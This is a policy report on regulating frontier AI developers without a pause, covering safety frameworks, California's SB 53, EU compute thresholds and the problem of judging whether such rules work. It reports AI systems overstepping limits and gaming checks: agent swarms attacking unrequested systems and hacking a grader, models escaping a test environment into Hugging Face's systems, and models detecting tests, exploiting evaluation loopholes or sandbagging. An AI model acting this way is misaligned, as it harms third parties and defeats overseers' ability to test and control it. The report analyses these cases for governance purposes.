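# Governing frontier AI developers without a pause: the measures and the evidence that they work

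## What these measures are and what would show that they work

Governments and AI companies use measures to reduce the risks of the most capable AI systems while companies continue to build them. These risks include the use of AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons, and the loss of human control over the systems. Developers publish plans for handling dangerous capabilities, government institutes test models, companies report incidents to regulators, and the United States restricts exports of the chips needed for training.

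These measures apply mainly to *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) places them within a wider class, foundation models, which take large amounts of data and computing power to produce and can be used in many different applications. The most capable models are soon overtaken. The report's examples for March 2025 included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, and much stronger models have since replaced both. A *frontier developer* is a company that trains frontier models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Each law sets its own test for which models count, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank's comparison of rules up to June 2026, found that US states and foreign governments still disagree on key definitions.

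*Compute* is the processing power that developers use to train or run a model. The usual measure of a training run is its total FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it takes. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers inside the model until its outputs are good enough, and the final values are the *model weights*. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model, even without the developer's consent. An *open-weight model* is one whose weights the developer lets anyone download.

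A *pause* is a halt to the training of more capable models, by one developer or by all, for a set time or until some condition is met.

### What the measures act on

| Acts on | Measures | Intended effect |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Safety frameworks, outside audits, incident reports | Officials and the public learn what models can do and how developers handle the danger |
| Permission | Tests before release, approval by a regulator | A dangerous model stays off the market until its developer fixes the problem |
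| Access | Security for model weights, limits on who may use the strongest models, controls on chips | Criminals and hostile states cannot run the strongest models or train their own |
| Incentives | Liability, insurance, protection for whistleblowers | Carelessness costs the developer money, and employees can report danger without losing their jobs |

A safety framework is a document in which a developer states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The groups in the table overlap. Whistleblower protection changes what an employee stands to lose, but its purpose is to bring out information, so the legal researchers Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, treat it as a way for governments to learn about risks. The groups also depend on one another. Winter and Bullock point out that a company with secure weights can delay the release of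 a dangerous model until safeguards are ready. The delay does not stop a foreign power that already has a copy from using it.

### Where a pause begins

Several of these measures stop something, and the line between them and a pause is blurred.

A company may withhold one model, as OpenAI did in September 2026 with a model that fell short of the company's own alignment standards. This is not a pause as defined above, because the company can keep training the successor and may even use the withheld model internally to help. It would become a pause if the company also stopped training anything more capable until it had solved the problem.

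A regulator who blocks one release is in much the same position, because the order applies to the model's sale, not its training. The distinction between restricting sales and restricting training matters less if the regulator refuses every model above some level of capability. Developers could still train such models, but they couldn't sell them to pay for the next, larger training run. A regulator that could also reject development plans could stop the training directly.

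The hardest case is a law that limits how fast capabilities grow, which some bills before Congress would allow. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), called for slower progress across the industry but insisted that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, went further and proposed legal speed limits on recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI systems build the next generation of AI systems. Anthropic adopted two restrictions of its own at the same time, which the newsletter writer Parekh (2026) described in *AI*. It will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve the next one (Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days), and it will delay its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least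 six weeks.

The 14-day wait is not a pause, since staff and older models can keep working on the next model. The six-week delay does look like one, because a single developer halts the main stage of training a more capable model for a set time. Yet in the same essay Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". The two positions are compatible if "pausing" means a long halt by everyone. But then pacing differs from pausing only in how long it lasts and how many companies take part, and a strict enough speed limit would amount to a pause.

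A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled on 23 September 2026 would clearly impose a pause. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), it would ban AI that exceeds human cognition across domains or is capable of destroying humanity, and would halt the development of other advanced AI until a new federal department had issued safety rules. Those rules would require developers to submit plans before development and obtain approval before public release. The pause would therefore end once the government had set up the kind of permission system that other people propose instead of a pause.

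### The argument over stopping short

Both camps face what the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the "evidence dilemma". AI systems gain capabilities quickly, while evidence about their risks comes slowly and is hard to assess. Governments that act too early may entrench rules that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave the public exposed to serious harm.

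Winter and Bullock propose to escape the dilemma by preparing to regulate. They assume that AI as consequential as the industrial revolution may well arrive within ten years, that nobody knows what it will be able to do or how best to govern it, that governments will end up with some oversight of a technology of such military importance, and that they need years to build the capacity for it. They therefore argue that governments should hold off on restrictive rules and spend heavily now on information, testing, security standards and expert staff. In their view, almost no price is too high, even if there is a 95 per cent chance that the money for a given measure is wasted. The burden on companies would be small. Winter and Bullock reckon that a reporting rule which the Biden administration proposed, and which the government later abandoned, would have required about five companies to each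 send one email every few months.

Their best argument against stricter rules is that governments have a poor record of predicting technology. In 1992 Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act to deal with home taping, and the personal computer made it mostly obsolete almost immediately. Rules are also hard to undo. Winter and Bullock add that if democracies halted research, it would continue in authoritarian states. They also say that a moratorium had no realistic chance of becoming law soon in the United States or Europe, so even people who want one should support the lighter measures in the meantime.

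California's experience fits that last point. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an ambitious safety bill, in 2024. The state then passed SB 53, a transparency law that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) called "much narrower" and "very light-touch". *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains that SB 53 is also meant to ease the evidence dilemma: companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, government bodies check the claims, and later policies can draw on the results.

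The fourth assumption also poses a problem for Winter and Bullock's strategy. If governments need years to build capacity and the danger is months away, they will not finish preparing in time. Amodei wrote in September 2026 about an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the grader scoring them. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. This is one executive's forecast and may be wrong, but Winter and Bullock themselves acknowledge that preparation might stop being enough, and their strategy depends on a fairly long gap between clear warning and serious harm.

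People who want a slowdown or a pause also cite competition as a reason. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing automated AI research. The signatories say the world lacks these tools, but they did not ask for an immediate pause. One signatory, Leo Gao of OpenAI, wrote, "No individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally." If he is right, better information will not be enough by itself, because a company that fully understands a risk will still expect its rivals to go ahead.

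Sanders argued for a mandatory halt more bluntly: "If the leaders acknowledge they are losing control it is irresponsible" to let them build more advanced products. Casar said that letting companies make voluntary commitments based on their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry". This is a good objection to voluntary commitments, but a binding approval rule would answer it without a pause. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, raises a similar objection to Amodei's own plan. He agrees that commercial incentives drive a race to the bottom, and doubts that the industry should be trusted to regulate itself, least of all the company currently winning the race.

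I think a sceptic would agree with supporters that the strongest reason for a slowdown is that time is useful in its own right.

Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about deception or loss of control. Current models show such behaviour, so researchers could make good use of an extra year or two, which a transparency law does not give them.

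Much of this disagreement is about facts. Winter and Bullock's argument depends on the lighter measures producing information that officials then use. Their critics expect developers to comply and otherwise carry on as before. Testing either claim requires care about what counts as evidence.

### Four levels of evidence

People who say that a rule "works" may mean any of four things:

1. Adoption: a government or company has put the rule in place.
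2. Compliance: developers obey it.
3. Conduct: developers do something they would not otherwise have done.
4. Harm: fewer people suffer, or the damage is smaller, than without the rule.

A hypothetical law might require developers to test, before releasing a frontier model, whether it helps a beginner make a biological weapon, and to publish the result. Anyone could check that the law had been adopted by looking up the statute. If five developers released a total of eight models in the first year and published a result for each, they would have complied fully, and an official could confirm most of it in an afternoon.

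Showing that the law changed companies' conduct is harder. If four of the five companies already published such results before the law, it can have led only one more to do so. It might still have made the other four test more thoroughly or delay a release after a bad result, but to show this a researcher would need records from before and after the law, internal documents or testimony from employees. To show that the law reduced harm, a researcher would have to show that fewer people succeed in making biological weapons than would have without it, and nobody can observe how many would have.

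Existing rules can fail at each of these steps. Winter and Bullock note that the state transparency laws essentially require companies to produce documents like those they already produced voluntarily, so compliance alone reveals little about conduct. ARI, an advocacy group, objects in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that a developer who discloses a risk under SB 53 has no duty to mitigate it. A change in conduct may also not reduce harm. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a conscientious developer could run every test, act on every result and still release a dangerous model.

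Evidence about harm is scarce for several reasons, and the rarity of catastrophes is probably the hardest to overcome. Suppose that without a rule, catastrophes would occur at random, on average once every 20 years, and that the rule halves the rate. The chance of five years without a catastrophe is then about 78 per cent without the rule and 88 per cent with it, so five such years provide almost no evidence about whether the rule works. A catastrophe-free period would have to last about 120 years to be 20 times as likely with the rule as without it, and AI will change during that time.

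There are very few frontier developers, so a change of leadership at one of them could outweigh the effect of a law. There is also no comparison group, because a company that changes a model to satisfy California will usually sell the same model elsewhere, and the companies the law does not cover differ in many other ways from those it does. Comparing the years before and after a law does not help much, because capabilities, competition and other governments' rules change in the same period. Finally, the rules are new. In November 2026, about a year after SB 53 passed, Singer and colleagues still treated basic matters, such as which companies the policy should cover and how to sort incident reports, as choices for California to make.

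Near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not, are more common than catastrophes, so researchers have more of them to count. But a rise in reported near misses could mean either that a reporting rule is working or that the danger is growing.

### What other industries can add

Unlike AI, other industries have many firms, frequent accidents and decades of records. When an agency randomly picks which workplaces to inspect, for example, researchers can fairly compare those it inspected with those it did not. Such studies can show whether inspections, fines or publicity change what managers do, and sometimes whether they reduce injuries.

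Historical cases are weaker evidence but can still reveal a mechanism. Bommasani and colleagues argue for public transparency by citing the tobacco industry, where the suppression of independent research kept consumers from making informed choices. They note that AI companies do not necessarily share tobacco companies' motives. They also cite seat belt rules and building codes as having supported both innovation and public trust. Readers cannot tell from cases chosen for their lessons how often the same measures failed elsewhere.

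Bommasani and colleagues also argue that evidence need not come from observed harm, since people can predict the damage from a nuclear weapon without watching one explode. They can, but only because the physics is well understood, whereas Bommasani and colleagues themselves describe the science of evaluating AI as immature.

Findings from other industries apply better to AI when they concern how companies behave than when they concern how much harm a measure prevents. Managers at an AI company probably respond to fines and publicity somewhat as managers elsewhere do, so a study of factories can bear on their conduct. But some AI models, unlike boilers, behave differently when they are being inspected, so a study that finds 10 per cent fewer injuries in inspected factories cannot be used to estimate how much inspections would reduce harm from AI. Failures may be more instructive than successes.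 If auditors whom a company pays overlook pollution that anyone could measure, there is little reason to expect the same arrangement to work better when the hazard is a capability that nobody yet knows how to measure well.

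## How rules decide which models and companies they cover

A law on frontier AI has to define which models and companies it covers. Legislators want to cover the dangerous ones, but nobody can measure how dangerous a model is before it exists, so they use proxies: the compute or money used for training, the developer's revenue, a regulator's judgement, or the model's results on capability tests.

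### The tests in use

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. (CSIS gives January 2027, but that is when the first annual review is due.) The statute, which AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) reproduces in full, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A company that has trained or begun training such a model is a frontier developer. It is a *large* frontier developer if it and its affiliates had combined revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the law's duties apply only to companies that meet both tests, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted. A smaller frontier developer must still report critical safety incidents and publish basic facts about each new model, but it doesn't need a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act and a Massachusetts bill ended up with the same two thresholds, according to CSIS.

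The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which mainly means models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Under Article 51(2), the Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission within two weeks, and may argue that the model poses no systemic risk (Heim and Koessler, 2024, *Training Compute Thresholds*).

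The European Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold. Annex XIII of the Act lists what the Commission should consider, including the model's size, training data and number of users. For the models behind AI agents, the Commission says that autonomy or the use of tools can determine whether it designates them. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce them a year later, as announced in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

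Some American bills have used training cost to decide which models they cover. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and over $100 million in compute. A Michigan bill would cover a model that cost over $5 million if its developer had also spent $100 million on models in the past 12 months. CSIS thinks the $5 million threshold is aimed at models like DeepSeek-R1, a strong Chinese model that reportedly cost only $6 million.

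A rule could drop these substitutes and test capability directly. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls an AI system "frontier" if its results on a wide range of general benchmarks are no more than a year behind the leaders'. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wants Congress to have CAISI write and update a definition based on dangerous capabilities. The US government already uses a classified capability test in its own testing of models. Such definitions can keep up with the technology, but a developer cannot be sure before training whether its model will meet them, and under a relative test the answer also depends on what rivals release. Compute does better on two criteria that California's Department of Technology must consider in its annual review of SB 53's definitions: whether developers can tell in advance if the law covers them, and whether outsiders can check.

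### Counting the operations

For an ordinary language model, a simple formula estimates the compute used in the main training run:

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The parameters are the model's weights, and the tokens are the word fragments in the training text. The factor of six is there because training takes about two operations per parameter to run the model on each token and about four to work out how to adjust the parameter.

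Training a model with 1 trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, which exceeds both thresholds. Training a model with 200 billion parameters on the same data takes 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, so the EU's presumption applies to it and California's definition does not. Many current models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and the formula counts only that fraction. Training a model with 1 trillion parameters that uses 200 billion per token therefore also takes 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP on the same data.

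The other method is to multiply the number of chips by their speed and running time. Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. At that rate, a training run of 10^26 operations would take 50,000 of them more than ten weeks. A cloud company can estimate a customer's computing use this way without seeing the model or its training data.

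### How many models exceed each threshold

In May 2026, CSIS used estimates from the research institute Epoch AI to count three known models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and around fifteen trained with between 10^25 and 10^26. In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, as the largest known training run, although xAI had released the model more than a year earlier.

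The true number of models above California's threshold is almost certainly higher than three. In May 2025, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* projected about 30 by the start of 2027 (10 in its low scenario and 80 in its high one) and more than 200 by 2030. Part of the gap between three and 30 may exist because developers trained fewer such models than projected, but they have also largely stopped publishing compute figures. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a speculative forum post, lists a run of 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP as "probably" Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, which is not among the three.

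When a developer doesn't disclose a model's compute, Epoch AI often estimates it from benchmark scores, using models with known compute as a guide. In a test on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, which is too imprecise to settle close cases. Epoch's list of models above 10^25, which dates from about mid-2025, puts GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25, below California's threshold, while CSIS counts it as above. An average-sized error would be enough to put the model above that threshold. The same list has 33 models above the EU threshold and another 22 that Epoch could not rule out.

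A developer knows much more than outsiders do about the compute used in its own training runs, though *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) warns that companies do not necessarily track the exact figure. The facts that SB 53 requires a developer to publish about a new model do not include training compute, so if a company publishes nothing, outsiders may be unable to tell whether it is breaking the law or exempt from it.

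### How thresholds age

Better algorithms and data keep reducing the compute needed to reach a given capability. If this compute falls by a factor of *r* each year, a developer can match a model trained with 10^26 FLOP using 10^25 FLOP after log 10 / log *r* years, or about two years if *r* is 3.

The algorithms used to train models probably become more than three times as efficient each year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a rate of about three, but bases it on the price of running models rather than on training. For training, Anson Ho's best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from February 2026, is tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gets a higher figure by tracking the least compute that any model has needed to reach each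 level of capability.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Where the rate comes from | Time until 10^25 FLOP matches a 10^26 model |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | Low end of Epoch AI's range | 3 years 4 months |
| 3-fold | Commonly assumed rate | 2 years 1 month |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI's best guess | 1 year |
| 50-fold | High end of Epoch AI's range | 7 months |
| 60-fold | MIRI's main estimate | 7 months |

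Ho calls the evidence for these rates "pretty shoddy" and notes that the error bars on published estimates run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold. If his central guess is right, a model that was efficient for its time and took 10^26 FLOP in September 2025, when Newsom signed California's SB 53, could be matched by December 2026 with about 7 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below even the EU threshold.

Whether legislators should keep lowering the compute threshold depends on what the rule is for. If it is meant to cover models above a fixed level of danger, the threshold has to fall as training becomes more efficient. If it is meant to cover only the leading models, the threshold has to rise, because the compute in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, by Epoch AI's estimate. A fixed threshold serves neither purpose, because in a few years it could cover hundreds of models that are no longer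 at the frontier and miss small new ones that are just as capable as today's best.

Heim and Koessler add that the threshold could rise if experience shows that models of a given size are harmless, or if society gets better at defending itself. They also describe a threshold that adjusts automatically, such as one set at a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run to date. Based on known runs, that would now be about 5 × 10^25 operations. This kind of threshold would be hard to apply while companies keep their largest runs secret.

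The EU can adjust its threshold faster than California can. Under Article 51(3), the Commission must amend the threshold when technical progress makes that necessary, and it can do so without a new statute. In California, the Department of Technology can recommend a change, but only the Legislature can make it.

### Compute that the count misses

Training compute would be an imperfect guide even if efficiency stood still, because developers have other ways to make a model more capable.

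*Distillation* trains a small model to imitate the outputs of a large one. In an early case that Epoch AI cites, DistilBERT kept 97 per cent of the performance of its parent model, BERT, using 3 per cent as much training compute. SB 53's definition has no provision for the compute used to train the parent model. An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act did cover distilled models that cost at least $5 million, but legislators removed the clause. CSIS thinks they were probably right, because a rule that names one technique misses small, powerful models made with another.

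Rules based on training compute must also settle whether to count the training that follows the main run, such as fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers. Heim and Koessler recommended in 2024 that regulators ignore this compute, because it was usually around 1 per cent of the total and developers repeat the process many times. They acknowledged that later training could improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would, but doubted that it would let models skip whole generations. Their advice fits recent models poorly. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that OpenAI used less compute in total on GPT-5 than on the older GPT-4.5, because it put its effort into later training on a smaller model. Grok 4 trained on more data than any earlier model, but Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models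 gone?* reports that testers did not find it markedly better than GPT-5. Ranking these models by compute would therefore not show which is more capable. California and the EU both count later training, and the EU also counts the compute used to generate artificial training data.

Neither of them counts the compute used when a model runs. A model can often solve a harder problem if it reasons for longer, or if it makes many attempts and keeps the best. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, suggests that a capability which needs 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers at once might need only 10^24 in one that works this way, though these figures are illustrative rather than measured. Counting this compute toward the threshold would be awkward because it depends on what each customer does after release, and Ansari notes that monitoring individual queries raises privacy problems that monitoring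 training runs does not.

### The case for compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler accept much of this criticism. They argue that compute predicts how well a model fits its training data, that fit predicts capability, and that capability predicts risk, though each prediction is imperfect. They defend compute because they think it is a better starting point than the alternatives. A company can calculate it before training begins, an outsider can verify it without learning trade secrets, and using less of it normally makes the model weaker. Capability tests are better evidence of danger, but they are expensive, researchers disagree about how to run them, and either a developer or a deceptive model can deliberately score low.

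One proposal is to use compute only to decide which models deserve a closer look. A developer that crosses the threshold would notify the regulator and test the model, and the results would determine which safeguards it needs. Other laws work this way. The EU's Digital Services Act, for example, uses a threshold of 45 million monthly users to identify the largest online platforms, then requires them to assess their risks.

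Following a compute threshold with tests is a good answer to the complaint that such thresholds cover harmless models, since a harmless model can pass the tests and be freed from the extra duties. It does less about dangerous models below the threshold, because nobody is obliged to look more closely at them.

### Covering the company instead of the model

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes that frontier AI laws cover large developers rather than particular models or uses. SB 53 has a revenue test, but it can only narrow the law's coverage, because most duties apply only to large companies that have also trained a large model. A company with $50 billion in revenue that has never trained a model with more than 9 × 10^25 FLOP is not a frontier developer under the law.

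An incident in July 2026 shows what company-based coverage would change. OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The model mainly responsible was an internal one that OpenAI did not intend to release. SB 53 requires incident reports only for models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that public data does not show whether this model exceeded that threshold. LawAI recommends that frontier developers report qualifying incidents involving any of their foundation models, including internal ones and those still in training. Developers would then have to report a qualifying incident even if the model responsible was small, and nobody would need to work out the model's compute first.

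The usual objection to company-based tests is that they miss small developers. Bommasani and colleagues warn that tests of company size may miss a firm like DeepSeek while covering large companies that do little AI work. Revenue is an especially poor measure of a young company, because a start-up can raise billions from investors before it has any revenue. A test based on AI spending would cover such a start-up and exclude most supermarkets and banks, but it would still miss a small team that distils a dangerous model cheaply.

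How much this matters depends on timing. If large companies reach each dangerous capability first, rules for them give governments some warning before smaller developers catch up. At Epoch's central rate, the warning is short. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing for a 10^26-operation training run cost about $70 million in 2024, so a year later the same capability would have cost about $7 million, even if chip prices hadn't fallen. Many more organisations can afford that, and a threshold low enough to include them all would cover more developers than a regulator could handle.

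Designation lets the European Commission cover a single dangerous model from a small developer without covering other small developers' models. California's legislators considered and then dropped a weaker provision, under which the attorney general could have reported on such developers but could not have covered them without a new statute. SB 53 says only that smaller companies' models may become dangerous and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". The EU's power depends on the Commission learning about the model early enough. If the developer has already published the weights, designation can impose duties on the developer but cannot recall the copies.

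## Published safety frameworks and transparency laws

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act mainly require a large developer to write, publish and follow a safety framework. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023, before any law required it. The laws still let each company decide most of what its framework contains.

### One framework applied to one model

In 2026, a model called Astra became the first to reach the strictest category in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), and OpenAI published an account of how it handled this.

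OpenAI's framework tracks three capabilities: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. It covers a danger only if OpenAI can measure it, existing tools do not already create it, and the harm would be severe and either immediate or irreversible. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. California law sets a lower threshold for catastrophic risk, at just over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The framework can therefore exclude risks that state law counts as catastrophic, although OpenAI says its other safeguards cover many lesser harms.

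Each capability has a threshold called High and another called Critical. In cybersecurity, a model is High if it removes the bottlenecks that keep attackers from working at scale, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can invent and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets given only a broad goal. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development.

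OpenAI then runs automated tests on the model, deciding beforehand which scores would suggest that it has crossed a threshold. To find out what an attacker could get from the model, OpenAI tests a version that almost never refuses a request. If the results are inconclusive, the Safety Advisory Group, a group of company leaders, can ask for slower and more expensive work, such as laboratory studies or attacks by human experts.

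Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). The score was hard to interpret because the model might have seen the answers in training, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Astra did far better on it than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it found and used two previously unknown flaws. In separate trials run by experts, it broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system. OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical.

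The safeguards have to deal with both malicious users and misaligned models, which act against their developer's intentions without anyone asking them to. In tests where users tried to trick the models into forbidden cyber tasks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 per cent. Because some requests still got past Astra's refusals, OpenAI also screens conversations with separate classifiers and limits the most advanced cyber functions to approved users. To test for misalignment, OpenAI gave the models very hard tasks and left the surrounding security systems open to attack as a shortcut. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its normal safeguards, tried the shortcut in 56 per cent of tests and Astra in none. Astra's result is encouraging only if the model did not recognise that the shortcut was a test.

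Finally, the Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. The framework sets no numerical limit on the remaining risk. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra was Critical. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026).

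### From promise to law

| Measure | Starts | What it asks of developers | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | July 2023 | Test models before release, share information about risks, protect model weights | None |
| Seoul commitments | May 2024 | Publish a framework, and do not build or release a model whose risks exceed the company's own limits | None |
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | August 2025 | Assess and reduce systemic risks; companies that sign the Code send a framework to the AI Office | Fines, since August 2026 |
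| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a framework and follow it; publish a report on each new model | Fines |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Much the same as SB 53 | Fines |

The promise companies made at the Seoul summit was stricter in one respect than the American laws that followed, because it included a commitment to stop, which SB 53 does not require. The EU's Code keeps a version of this commitment. Companies that sign the Code must decide whether a model's systemic risk is acceptable and go ahead only if it is, but they set the criteria themselves.

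CSIS found that the most demanding US state bills failed. SB 53 passed, and Singer and colleagues note that it has inspired similar rules in Illinois and New York.

The EU's rules seem to have at least changed what companies write. In April 2025 OpenAI dropped persuasion from the dangers its Preparedness Framework tracks, saying it did not fit the definition of severe harm. But the EU's Code lists "harmful manipulation" as one of its four named risks, and OpenAI included it as a risk category in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written to comply with the Code and SB 53. OpenAI would probably not have added the category unprompted, though its inclusion doesn't prove that the company tests more thoroughly for manipulation.

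Anthropic also keeps its voluntary policy separate from the document it uses to comply with SB 53, which makes it harder for outsiders to know which commitments the state can enforce. The best-known frameworks may contain commitments that are missing from the compliance documents, and a company can drop those without breaking the law.

### What SB 53 requires and what it leaves to companies

Under SB 53, a large developer's framework must describe how the company sets and tests thresholds for dangerous capabilities, chooses safeguards, uses outside assessors, protects model weights and responds to incidents. It must also cover the company's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model evades oversight. The developer must review the framework every year and, within 30 days of making a material change, publish the new version and the reasons for the change.

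Before releasing a new frontier model, the developer publishes a report that summarises its risk assessments. It also sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use. The summary is due every three months unless the company proposes another reasonable schedule (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026). Companies may black out trade secrets and passages that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what they removed and keep the full text for five years, according to JD Supra's compliance guide, *California SB 53*.

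The law doesn't set a threshold, name a test or forbid the release of any model. A company could comply by writing and following a framework that lets it release almost anything. California also hasn't yet settled how detailed a framework must be, according to Singer and colleagues.

SB 53 gives companies a reason to avoid precise promises in their frameworks. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a company's failure to follow its own framework. The state can check whether a company kept a promise to run a test every three months, but a promise to test "as appropriate" gives it nothing to check. The law does forbid materially false statements about catastrophic risk and, for large developers, about whether they follow their frameworks, but vague statements are rarely false.

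A dispute in February 2026 shows how hard it is to establish a violation. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February and rated it High in cybersecurity. *They asked for regulation*, a critical blog post by Controlplane Labs, alleged that OpenAI had broken its own rules within six weeks of the law taking effect. A blog post is slim evidence of a legal violation, but the wording of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is ambiguous. The framework requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use of models rated High in cybersecurity. But the entry beside that rule describes a danger arising "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out long tasks without human direction. A critic can therefore read the rule as covering every model rated High in cybersecurity, while the company can read it as covering only those that are also highly autonomous.

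### How the promises and frameworks score

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on public evidence that they had kept their 2023 promises. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was a little over half. On protecting model weights, the average was 17 per cent and 11 companies scored zero. Companies have good reasons to keep security measures secret, so these low scores may reflect limited disclosure more than weak security.

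Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) published the most detailed study of the frameworks, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave a quotation and a reason for each of the 780 scores. The median overall score was 18 per cent, with Anthropic highest at 34 per cent and Cohere lowest at 8 per cent.

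They also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best practice of any rival on every criterion. It would get 54 per cent, so even the leader could improve a great deal without inventing anything. The breakdown is more useful than the totals:

| Part of the framework | Best practice of any company, combined | Median company |
|---|---|---|
| Governance: who decides and who checks | 75% | 20% |
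| Treatment: safeguards | 54% | 21% |
| Identification of risks | 47% | 16% |
| Analysis: setting limits and measuring against them | 39% | 17% |

A low score for analysis is partly excusable, since nobody yet knows how to measure many of these risks well. Low scores for governance are harder to excuse, because banks and airlines have had risk officers and internal auditors for decades. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was zero, seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit, and all 12 scored below 25 per cent on stating how much risk they would accept.

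The researchers work at SaferAI and based their criteria on an ideal framework that SaferAI had proposed earlier, so a low score partly reflects a company's disagreement with SaferAI about what belongs in a framework. The study also assesses only what companies wrote down, and their actual practices may be more or less careful than their documents suggest. The top score went to a version of Anthropic's policy that the company has since replaced.

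The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index grades companies on their wider safety practices, not only their published frameworks. In the December 2025 edition, the best grade was a C+, and no company got more than a D for its plans to keep control of AI that surpasses humans. The institute campaigns against building such systems, so it was unlikely to grade them leniently on this. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025, and noted that most risk management remains voluntary. The count is good evidence that companies are adopting frameworks, but it doesn't show that the frameworks changed anyone's conduct.

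### How companies have revised their frameworks

A safety framework does little to constrain a company that can rewrite it whenever it becomes inconvenient. Stelling and colleagues found several commitments that had weakened without a clear explanation. OpenAI and Anthropic have the best-documented histories of revising their frameworks.

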